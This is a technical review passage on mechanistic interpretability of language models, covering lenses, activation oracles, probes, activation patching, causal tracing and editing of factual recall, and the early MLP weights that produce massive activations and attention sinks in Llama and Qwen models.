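Here $x_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the output table. In effect, the lens applies one ready-made probe per vocabulary token.

Applying the logit lens to a middle layer assumes that the layer represents a word in the same direction as the last layer does. In *Evolution of LLM Stages*, an informal project page, Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues found that the lens predicts a repeat of the current token in the early layers of smaller Llama models, but not in those of larger ones. They couldn't tell whether this difference came from the models or from the lens.

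The tuned lens is designed to correct for changes in representation. It computes $W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}_{\text{final}}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)$. The matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ are trained separately for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction. For Llama 3 8B, each matrix has 16.8 million weights.

The logit lens can miss information that a layer's output contains, while the tuned lens can predict a token before the model has computed it. Suppose layer 15 represents "Eiffel Tower" in a direction perpendicular to the output vector for "Paris", and layer 20 converts the first into the second. The logit lens shows no sign of Paris after layer 15, although the layer's output already contains the information needed to produce it. The tuned lens can learn the conversion as part of $A_{15}$ and predict Paris five layers before the model does. The logit lens's error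 may help explain why Hu and colleagues' logit-lens measures placed the main transition in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so much later than their other measure did.

### Describing activations in sentences

A lens produces only single tokens. LatentQA, a task that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach to models including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The oracle is a further-trained copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and a question, such as whether a review is positive. After the oracle's layer 1, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's vector $h$:

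$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there. The oracle's training data consisted of about a million examples, divided among questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words before or after the activation. Training took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B.

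The oracle could answer correctly by reconstructing the input text from the activation and using only that text, so a correct answer doesn't show that it has extracted anything more. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a baseline given only the text matched or beat verbalization methods on a set of fact-extraction tasks with Llama 3.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore also tested knowledge that was absent from the text. They trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle the activations from prompts that contained only a name. The oracles for open models identified attributes such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. They also used versions of Gemma-2-9B trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for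 the best earlier interpretability method.

Repeated sampling can expose some of an activation oracle's invented answers, but not mistakes it makes every time. In a secret-word test in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), 46.6% of single answers were right. Among cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but these made up only 19.4% of all cases. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) likewise found that agreement among 20 samples gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers. Asking the oracle to state its own confidence gave no useful signal.

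In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both learn to reduce the reconstruction error, which rewards informative descriptions but doesn't require every claim in them to be true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the autoencoder released for Qwen2.5-7B. A separate language model, given only the autoencoder's description, picked the right continuation of the text from ten candidates 98.0% of the time. To measure confabulation, another judge split each description into single claims and checked each one against the source text. It found 92.6% of the claims unsupported or contradicted.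 In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description had "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names.

The 92.6% measures descriptions against the text rather than the activation, so a correct description of something the model inferred but the text doesn't state would also count as unsupported. But the invented names are plainly wrong. When Lek and colleagues retrained the autoencoder, unsupported claims and writing defects also increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description's theme is usually more reliable than its details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

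### Whether the result belongs to the probe or the model

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell whether a sentence mentions a European city. If the same cities appear in the training and test sentences, the probe can memorize which ones are European, even if the model doesn't represent continents.

A control task measures this risk of memorization. The researcher gives each city a random label, keeps that label in every sentence that mentions the city, and trains the same kind of probe. If the probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the random one, memorization could account for most of its success. If it scores 55% on the random one, memorization is a much less likely explanation. It also helps to test the probe on cities absent from training, or to hold out whole topics, as Bürger and colleagues did.

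Even a probe that passes this test may have found information that the model ignores. One way to find out is to erase the direction $w$ from the activation and let the remaining layers run:

$$x_{\text{erased}} = x - \frac{w^\top x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Removing the component of $x = (3, 4)$ along $w = (1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. If such a removal changes the model's answers more than removing an unrelated component of similar size does, the model probably uses something in that direction. If the answers don't change, the model may not use the removed information, or another copy of it may remain.

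Such copies seem to be common. Bürger and colleagues removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations and trained new probes. The new probes still separated true from false statements about cities, but a probe trained on affirmative and negated city statements no longer worked on other topics. Erasing one direction is often not enough to stop a linear probe, which can still beat guessing if the average vectors for true and false statements differ in any other direction. Bürger and colleagues didn't test how the erasure affected the model's answers.

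A probe may be able to read information that the model is not yet using. In Llama models, Gandikota and colleagues report that probes can read the answer seven to nine layers before interventions show that the model uses it. They suspect that the probes may be picking up the first faint traces of the answer.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. In those above 1 billion, probes detected false output better than chance, but pushing activations along the probe's direction did not produce factual answers in any of the seven. The direction may reflect a consequence of the error, such as uncertainty, rather than its cause. Simple measures of the model's confidence in its output detected errors better than the probes did in every model above 410 million parameters.

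## Activation patching and the recall of facts

Activation patching, unlike a probe, can show whether the model uses the information in a vector such as the one at "Tower".

### The procedure on one pair of prompts

Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They have the same number of tokens and differ in only one, so each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The procedure has four steps:

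1. Run the model on the France prompt (the clean run) and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the Italy prompt (the counterfactual run).
3. Run the Italy prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one position with the stored one. All later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the logit difference $m$, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", in the three runs.

Suppose $m$ is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the counterfactual run and 3 in the patched run. The patch has then moved the answer by 7 out of a possible 10:

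$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{counterfactual}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{counterfactual}}} = \frac{3-(-4)}{6-(-4)} = 0.7$$

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Values below 0 or above 1 also occur.

Some of these effects are known in advance. The two prompts differ only at the country, so replacing the residual stream there before layer 0 turns the Italy run into the France run, and $E$ is 1. Replacing the stream at "is" after the last layer also gives 1, because the logits come from that vector alone. Between these two points, once the effect at the country token starts to fall, attention has already copied some of the relevant information to later tokens, and once the effect at "is" starts to rise, that information has begun to reach "is".

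### Choices that change the result

The example copies clean activations into a counterfactual run, which researchers call restoring or denoising. The reverse, copying counterfactual activations into the clean run, is called corrupting or noising. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), restoring shows which activations are sufficient to bring a behaviour back, and corrupting shows which are necessary to maintain it.

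Restoring a component and corrupting it can give opposite results. Suppose the MLPs of layers 5 and 9 each add enough to the residual stream to produce "Paris". Restoring either one in a corrupted run recovers the answer, but corrupting either one in a clean run doesn't change the answer because the other MLP's contribution is enough. If a later neuron needs both contributions, corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one doesn't recover it. Corrupting a component can also fail to reveal its role because other components offset part of the damage, an effect called self-repair.

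The result also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a coordinate is 11 for France, 9 for Italy and 10 on average over all prompts. Setting it to zero removes the average of 10 along with the information about the country, and later layers may never have received such a value in training. Setting it to 10 removes only what distinguishes France from a typical prompt. Setting it to 9, the value from the Italy run, tests the difference between the two countries and preserves everything the prompts share, including the request for a capital.

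The second run can also be created by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends exchanging tokens instead, because it found tentative evidence that some kinds of corruption push a model outside its normal operation. It also found that the choice of metric can change the conclusions. For example, probabilities exaggerate some effects and hide others. A patch that raises the right answer's logit by 3 relative to all others raises a probability of 50% to 95%, but a probability of 0.1% to only 2%.

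Researchers must also choose how many layers to patch at once. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's knowledge of drug groups. Restoring the output of a single MLP had minimal effect, whereas restoring a window of about ten MLPs in layers 0 to 10 consistently helped. But patching a window doesn't show which of its layers caused the effect, so a strong result "at layer 5" may come from any layer up to 10.

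Weak effects at every layer are equally hard to interpret. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) measured average effects near zero at all depths in LLaMA-2 13B. It warns that this doesn't prove the computation is spread over many layers, because the test may have missed a localized mechanism. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model, the same test fully restored the answer at every layer, which also doesn't show where the computation happens.

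### The account from GPT-2 and GPT-J

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues made patching a standard tool for studying facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of restoring. They gave GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored one activation at a time.

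Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token in the 15th layer brought back 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether recalling a fact depends on what the middle MLPs compute. They restored the stream at the last subject token but held the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring a very early layer now had no effect, while restoring a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. The MLPs in between must therefore compute something from the subject's name that the answer depends on. They proposed that these MLPs recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers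 copies the result to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined how information reaches the last token in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen positions over a range of layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The last token thus receives information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

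Through the layers, the vector at the last subject token comes to encode terms related to the subject, a process Geva and colleagues call enrichment. Applying the logit lens to this vector for "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL gave tokens such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the MLP updates in ten consecutive early layers reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention updates instead reduced it by less than 30%.

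The final step selects one attribute. The model's answer was the top token in at least one attention sublayer's update to the last position for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP sublayers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average when the logit lens was applied to the subject's vector, so attention did more than pass on the most prominent word. These measurements depend on the logit lens, which is least reliable in early layers, and about a third of the prompts didn't show the attention pattern.

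### Where Llama and Qwen recall facts

Newer tests on Llama and Qwen found that early layers matter most at the subject in both families, but that the role of attention differs between them. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, using 100 facts that the models answered correctly. In the Llama models, restoring early MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effect. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs there also had a large effect.

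A severing test like that of Meng and colleagues did not confirm the difference. Choe and colleagues severed the layers with the most concentrated effects, and the restored probability fell as follows:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the two families look almost the same. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention because the information can take other routes, so they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. Blocking early attention this way did substantial damage in most Qwen models and in Llama-3.2-3B, while Llama-3.1-8B depended mainly on early MLPs. The models don't divide neatly by family, and neither head count nor MLP width explains the division.

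Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. Their results support the weaker claim that recall needs these layers at the subject token. Attention could, for example, help assemble the vector that the MLPs use to look up the fact. The researchers ruled out one version of this explanation, in which attention only joins the pieces of a long name, by showing that the pattern remained in Qwen2.5-1.5B with one-token subjects.

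*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B more directly, but on rules instead of facts about single subjects. It traced MLP activations and found that, in both models, the effects peaked in earlier layers when the prompt expressed the rule as a formula or a description, and in middle layers when it gave a particular instance.

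In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how much processing a prompt's subject needs in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer, so that all later layers received the same vectors. The subject needs no further processing after the earliest layer at which they could freeze the vectors and the model still answered "German".

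They then searched for layers they could skip before that point. The vectors for "Angela Merkel" passed only through a chosen set of layers, while the skipped layers received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. A second search allowed the path to end at any depth.

| Average per fact | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
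| Last layer needed at the subject | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Layers on the main path | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Last layer of the second path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Layers on the second path | 8.5 | 9.5 |

If "Eiffel Tower" behaves like the average subject, Llama can name the city without the changes layer 15 makes at "Tower". This fits the earlier finding that skipping layers in the second half of the model at previous positions hardly affects later tokens. But subjects vary widely, and some needed processing up to layer 15 or even 20.

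The subject's finished vector is often not enough to produce the right answer. When Hochman and colleagues supplied it only to the later layers and gave all earlier layers counterfactual activations, the answer was wrong in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen3. In a normal run, other tokens apparently receive some information from the subject in those earlier layers.

The second paths show that other sets of layers can produce the same answer, but Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the model uses them in a normal run. The depth of these paths also depends on which vectors the skipped layers receive. When those layers received the subject's own earlier vectors instead of those for Bill Gates, Llama's second path ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, while the main path hardly changed.

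### Editing a fact in another layer

If patching finds the layer that stores a fact, changing that layer should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this idea with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a single matrix, the one that holds the down vectors of one MLP. Let $W$ be this matrix and $k_*$ the neuron activations at the last subject token, so that the MLP writes $Wk_*$ to the stream. ROME first searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer when the MLP writes it instead. It then changes the weights to

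$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the edited MLP writes the new vector for this subject. The matrix $C$ summarizes the neuron activations on ordinary text and keeps the change small for other inputs. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases on a standard test.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results barely predict how well an edit will work, although ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing located the facts. The study traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one separately at nine depths. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Tracing alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the layer raised the total to only 94.8%. At layer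 5, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the variation probably comes from failed edits at the last layer. At every other tested depth, ROME reached over 96% of the maximum possible improvement, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, measures of success and tasks, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the task most similar to tracing.

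Some later results look more favourable to tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing strength and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In the other, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits worked well far beyond the layers that tracing identified. These figures compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing can pick the right layer for an individual fact. Tracing could identify a good layer on average and still fail at that. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further work that supports Hase and colleagues' result in other models, and proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead.

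A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited location held the original information. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations. In their example, these edits could change the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

ROME's search for $v_*$ helps to explain this, because it accepts any vector that later layers will turn into the new answer, even if the old fact is in a different layer. If several MLPs together add 3 to the logit of "Seattle", an edit elsewhere that adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" outweighs them without changing their weights. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, which is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured. Hase and colleagues found this puzzling because they expected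 layer order to matter. But swapping neighbouring middle layers often does little harm, so new information can probably enter the stream at several depths. Hochman and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which an edit works because it changes a stage that the subject has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored.

"Layer 5 stores this fact" can therefore mean at least three things: the model loses the fact without the layer's weights, changing those weights changes the answer, or the information first appears in the residual stream at that layer. Editing weights tests only the second. Causal tracing comes closest to testing the third, but later layers may still need to process a restored vector before the model can produce the answer.

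The weights that an edit changes also serve other purposes. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, made 20,000 edits in Qwen3-8B with AlphaEdit, a method that restricts each change to directions that ordinary text hardly uses. When they used Wikipedia to identify these directions, the edited model's accuracy on grade-school math problems was only 10.9%, compared with 79.9% when they used text generated by the model itself. Wikipedia text apparently makes little use of some directions that the same MLPs need for arithmetic, so AlphaEdit did not protect them.

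### What patching a whole layer leaves open

Patching the residual stream at "Tower" after layer 15 replaces the token's embedding and 32 updates at once, so a strong effect doesn't show which update mattered. Patching only the output of layer 15's MLP is more specific, but it doesn't show whether the whole effect comes from a few dozen neurons or from thousands that each add a little. Researchers can narrow the test further by replacing individual neurons' activations or a few directions within the output vector.

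Patching the stream also can't distinguish a layer that computes something from one that passes it on unchanged. Suppose the effect at "Tower" is 0.9 both before and after layer 15. The stream may already have represented Paris before layer 15, or it may have represented only the Eiffel Tower, which layer 15 then converted into Paris. The effect would be the same in both cases, because a patch before layer 15 restores the representation of the tower and the layer then converts it as usual. To separate these cases, the researcher has to restore the stream before layer 15 while holding the layer's update at its counterfactual value. If the effect disappears, the update was necessary, although it might still have copied the information from another token.

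In the drug study, tokens in the middle of the drug group's name had much larger effects than its last token, so the last subject token isn't the decisive one in every kind of prompt.

The location where patching recovers the answer can change completely when the prompt contains that answer. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B about facts stated in the prompt. Patching the subject in the question recovered none of the difference between the two answers at any layer, while patching the position where the text stated the answer recovered all of it until the last few layers. The test had only seven items. Blocking attention from the final position to the stated answer had a large effect only in layers 23 to 27, because much of the information had already travelled through other tokens.

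## The early MLP that creates massive activations

Researchers have traced how an MLP's weights produce at least one output that the model depends on. In many models, an early MLP writes a few enormous values, called massive activations, into the first token's vector. Many attention heads in later layers then give most of their attention to that token, which is called an attention sink. Sun and colleagues traced how the weights produce this sink. Their most detailed analysis was of Llama 2 7B, an older model whose layers also combine attention with a SwiGLU MLP.

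### Where the extreme values appear

Massive activations occur at a few tokens and in a few coordinates of the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, these coordinates are 788, 1384 and 4062, which become large together and in nearly the same proportions each time. Massive activations occur most often at the first token, but *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also lists line breaks, punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" among the positions of attention sinks.

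Massive activations also make it hard to store activations accurately in 8 bits. An 8-bit number has only 256 levels. If these are evenly spaced from −1,000 to 1,000, they are about 8 apart, and an ordinary activation of 2 rounds to zero.

Sun and colleagues found that massive activations appear abruptly in the output of one or two early MLPs. Later sublayers write to the same coordinates, but their updates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the values persist until a late sublayer adds similar amounts with the opposite sign. In Qwen2.5-7B, the MLPs of layers 3 and 4 create the values, and the MLP of layer 26 and the attention of layer 27 cancel them. In Llama 3 8B, the values probably start in layer 0 or 1, although the evidence conflicts, and the MLP of the last layer, layer 31, cancels them.

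### How the first token gets its direction

The first token can attend only to itself. Softmax over a single score gives a weight of 1, whatever the query and key are, so the attention sublayer's output is

$$\mathrm{Attn}(\hat x_0) = \sum_h W_O^{h} W_V^{g(h)}\,\hat x_0 = A\,\hat x_0$$

where $g(h)$ is the key-value head that query head $h$ uses. The matrix $A$ is the same for every prompt. (In Qwen2.5, the bias on the values adds a constant vector.) In Llama 2 7B, these fixed maps turn the first token's vector towards one particular direction, the trigger direction, to which the next MLP responds strongly.

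The first token never receives information from later ones, so one run per token is enough to test a whole vocabulary. Sun and colleagues put every token in first position and checked for massive activations. These appeared for 99.77% of the tokens in Llama 3 8B and 98.40% in Qwen2.5-7B. The same tokens rarely produced them at later positions, so being first matters far more than the token's meaning. The few exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values.

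Periods and line breaks come to align with the trigger direction in a different way. Their embeddings are largest in the coordinates that the normalization scales up most, so their normalized vectors are unusually long. In several early heads, each of these tokens then attends mostly to itself, so the head's output is close to what it would be if no tokens came before it.

### Deriving the amplification

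At the tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, the gate values as a whole pass through SiLU with little change. Neuron $i$'s activation is then approximately the product of its two dot products, $(g_i^\top \hat x)(u_i^\top \hat x)$. Multiplying by coordinate $k$ of its down vector, $d_{i,k}$, and adding up all neurons gives coordinate $k$ of the MLP's output:

$$y_k \approx \sum_i d_{i,k}\,(g_i^\top \hat x)(u_i^\top \hat x) = \hat x^\top U_k\, \hat x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i d_{i,k}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

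This is a quadratic form, in which every term multiplies two coordinates of the input. Replacing $U_k$ with the symmetric matrix $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$ doesn't change the output, because $U_k$ and its transpose give the same result. A symmetric matrix can be split into perpendicular directions of length 1, its eigenvectors $s_r$, each with a strength $\lambda_r$, its eigenvalue:

$$\hat x^\top S_k\, \hat x = \sum_r \lambda_r\,(s_r^\top \hat x)^2$$

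For the coordinates that become huge, Sun and colleagues found that one eigenvalue far exceeds all the others, so a single term is enough. They also found that these coordinates share nearly the same main eigenvector $s$, which is the trigger direction. If $\lambda_k$ is the largest eigenvalue for coordinate $k$, then

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \hat x)^2$$

Normalization determines the length of $\hat x$. After division by the root mean square, the squared coordinates average 1, so they sum to the width $d$. (This assumes that the learned scales have been multiplied into the gate and up vectors, which changes nothing in the output.) The vector therefore has length $\sqrt d$. Since $s$ has length 1, the dot product is $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, and

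$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

In Llama 3 8B, where $d = 4{,}096$, a cosine of 0.5 gives an output of $1{,}024\lambda_k$, while a cosine of 0.05 gives only about $10\lambda_k$. For a vector in a random direction, the squared cosine averages $1/d$, so the expected output is $\lambda_k$. The same weights can therefore produce a huge value at the first token and very little at most others.

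The formula also explains why the proportions are constant. When two coordinates share the trigger direction, the angle cancels out, so the ratio of their outputs equals the ratio of their eigenvalues.

The large eigenvalue comes from a few neurons with unusually large entries in their down vectors and nearly parallel gate and up vectors. If $g_i = a s$ and $u_i = b s$ for numbers $a$ and $b$, the neuron contributes $d_{i,k}\,ab\,ss^\top$ to $U_k$, a matrix whose output depends only on the input's component along $s$.

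In an appendix, Sun and colleagues extend part of this analysis to newer models. In Llama 3 8B, the matrices $U_k$ for coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062 are much larger than the rest, and only in the MLPs that create or cancel massive activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, they find the same abrupt rise and fall in the residual stream. This supports the idea that an early MLP creates the massive activations in Qwen too, but doesn't establish that the MLP's gate is nearly linear.

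The derivation applies to the first token and a few others like it. The MLP also runs all its neurons on the remaining tokens, but the formula doesn't describe what they do there.

### From extreme values to attention sinks

The next attention sublayer receives a normalized copy of the vector. Suppose two coordinates are 800 and 600 and the other 4,094 have sizes of about 0.5. The root mean square is about 15.6, and dividing by it reduces the two large coordinates to about 51 and 38 and the others to about 0.03. A second token with the same two large values but unrelated small ones would have a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with the first. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of such tokens differ before the MLP that creates the massive activations and have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

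In the example, multiplying this vector by a head's key matrix gives approximately

$$k \approx 51\,w_1 + 38\,w_2$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two columns of $W_K$ for the large coordinates. The key is thus almost the same in every prompt, and Sun and colleagues found that such keys usually vary in only one or two dimensions. They omit the rotations that encode position. A key that attracts attention from any distance presumably relies on coordinate pairs that rotate slowly.

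This constant key creates a sink only in some heads, where queries from ordinary tokens match it better than they match other keys. For example, if the first token has a score of 8 and 500 other tokens have scores of 0, the first token receives 86% of the attention.

An attention sink lets a head add almost nothing to the residual stream. Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head can't ignore every token. But in many models the first token's value vector is close to zero, so attention to it adds little. If a head gives 90% of its weight to such a token, the other tokens contribute a tenth of what they would if the sink were absent.

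### Removing one MLP's output at one token

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this chain in Llama 3 8B by removing the output of layer 0's MLP at the first token, while keeping the attention update there and the MLP's output at all other positions. The first token's vector then remained no more than twice as long as the other tokens' vectors, instead of becoming at least a hundred times as long.

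The sinks disappeared too. The researchers counted a head as having a sink if the first token received at least 30% of its attention on average. Normally, 85% to 100% of the heads in the affected layers met this criterion, but after the ablation, none did in any layer. In Qwen2-7B, which has the same layer design as Qwen2.5-7B, they removed the MLP outputs of layers 3 and 4, the same two layers that Sun and colleagues identified in Qwen2.5-7B.

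The experiment shows that later attention in Llama 3 8B depends on what one MLP writes at a single position. This fits the idea that Llama-3.1-8B became incoherent without an early layer because it lost its massive activations. The idea fits Qwen2.5-7B less well, because its critical layer was layer 1 and massive activations don't appear until layer 3. Losing them could be the cause in Qwen only if layer 1 helps prepare the first token's vector.

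Massive activations and sinks are more closely linked in some models than in others. Across six models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.58 between layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and changes in the share of heads with sinks. They also mention cases in which sinks persisted after ablation removed other effects of the massive activation.

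### Compression in the middle layers

One of these other effects is a drop in the entropy of the middle layers. This entropy measures how evenly the squared length of all token vectors in a prompt, stacked into a matrix, is spread over perpendicular directions. It is 0 if all the squared length lies along one direction. In Llama 3 8B, the entropy normally falls to 0.02, but it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 when the MLP output was removed.

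A long first vector makes this drop unavoidable. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The direction of the first vector alone accounts for at least $M$, and the matrix's main direction accounts for at least as much, so its share $p_1$ satisfies

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}$$

If the first of 100 token vectors is 100 times as long as each of the others, $M$ is 10,000 and $R$ is 99, in units of an ordinary vector's squared length, so at least 99% of the total squared length lies along one direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version that also accounts for how closely the other vectors align with the first, though this adds little in practice.

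A low entropy for the whole matrix is little evidence that the vector at "Tower" has been compressed, because the bound holds even if the other 99 vectors are all perpendicular to one another and have lost no information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the matrix's compression to explain why probes and text-classification tasks often work best on middle layers, as part of a three-phase account of depth, but the proof doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Massive activations and good probe results occur at similar depths, but that doesn't show that one causes the other.

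### Two rival accounts

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger role to the normalization before the MLP. In Qwen3-4B, the researchers found one layer where the first token's normalized vector is much longer than those of other tokens, because the normalization's learned scales are large at the coordinates where that token has large values. When they removed this normalization, massive activations still appeared but were much smaller. When they removed the MLP instead, high values still arose in the middle layers and then faded.

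Much of this disagreement is about where to count the learned scales. Sun and colleagues multiply them into the MLP's weights, so a large scale appears in their formula as a larger eigenvalue. The other result is harder to reconcile with the title of Shi and colleagues' paper. If high values arise even without this layer's MLP, other layers must be able to produce them too.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that the gate is nearly linear. Mao, Chen and colleagues compared the vector of gate values at the first token before and after SiLU. If SiLU left the vector unchanged, the cosine between the two versions and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1.

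| Model | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The assumption is reasonable for Llama 2 7B, less accurate for the DeepSeek model (a further-trained Llama-3.1-8B), and wrong for the small Qwen2.5 model.

Their alternative starts from a single coordinate of the MLP's normalized input. In Llama 3.2 1B, coordinate 894 was 8.8 at the first token of one example, while every other coordinate was below 2 in size. If one coordinate $c$ has a very large positive value $z$, each neuron's gate value is about $z\,g_{i,c}$ and its up value about $z\,u_{i,c}$. SiLU passes the gate value nearly unchanged if it is positive and removes it if it is negative, which leaves

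$$y \approx z^2 \sum_{i:\; g_{i,c} > 0} g_{i,c}\, u_{i,c}\, d_i$$

The output again grows with the square of the input, but this version doesn't require every neuron's gate to be nearly linear. In Llama 3.2 1B, one neuron out of 8,192 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared contributions, and its down vector has the shape of the massive activation. In the DeepSeek model, two neurons account for most of the sum. The two formulas agree if the trigger direction points almost entirely along one coordinate.

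Mao and colleagues gave the MLP random inputs and moved the largest value to different coordinates. The MLP produced massive activations when the largest value was at coordinate 894, but not when it was at coordinate 0 or 1742.

A second experiment, with a less clear result, overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token in ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The token normally received 89% on average. This share barely changed for every value down to −2.5, including zero, and fell to 46% only at −7.5 and below. Removing the unusually large value therefore did not remove the sink, even though other tokens with values near zero in this coordinate showed no massive activations. The rest of the first token's vector must therefore contribute, which fits a trigger direction better than a single controlling coordinate.

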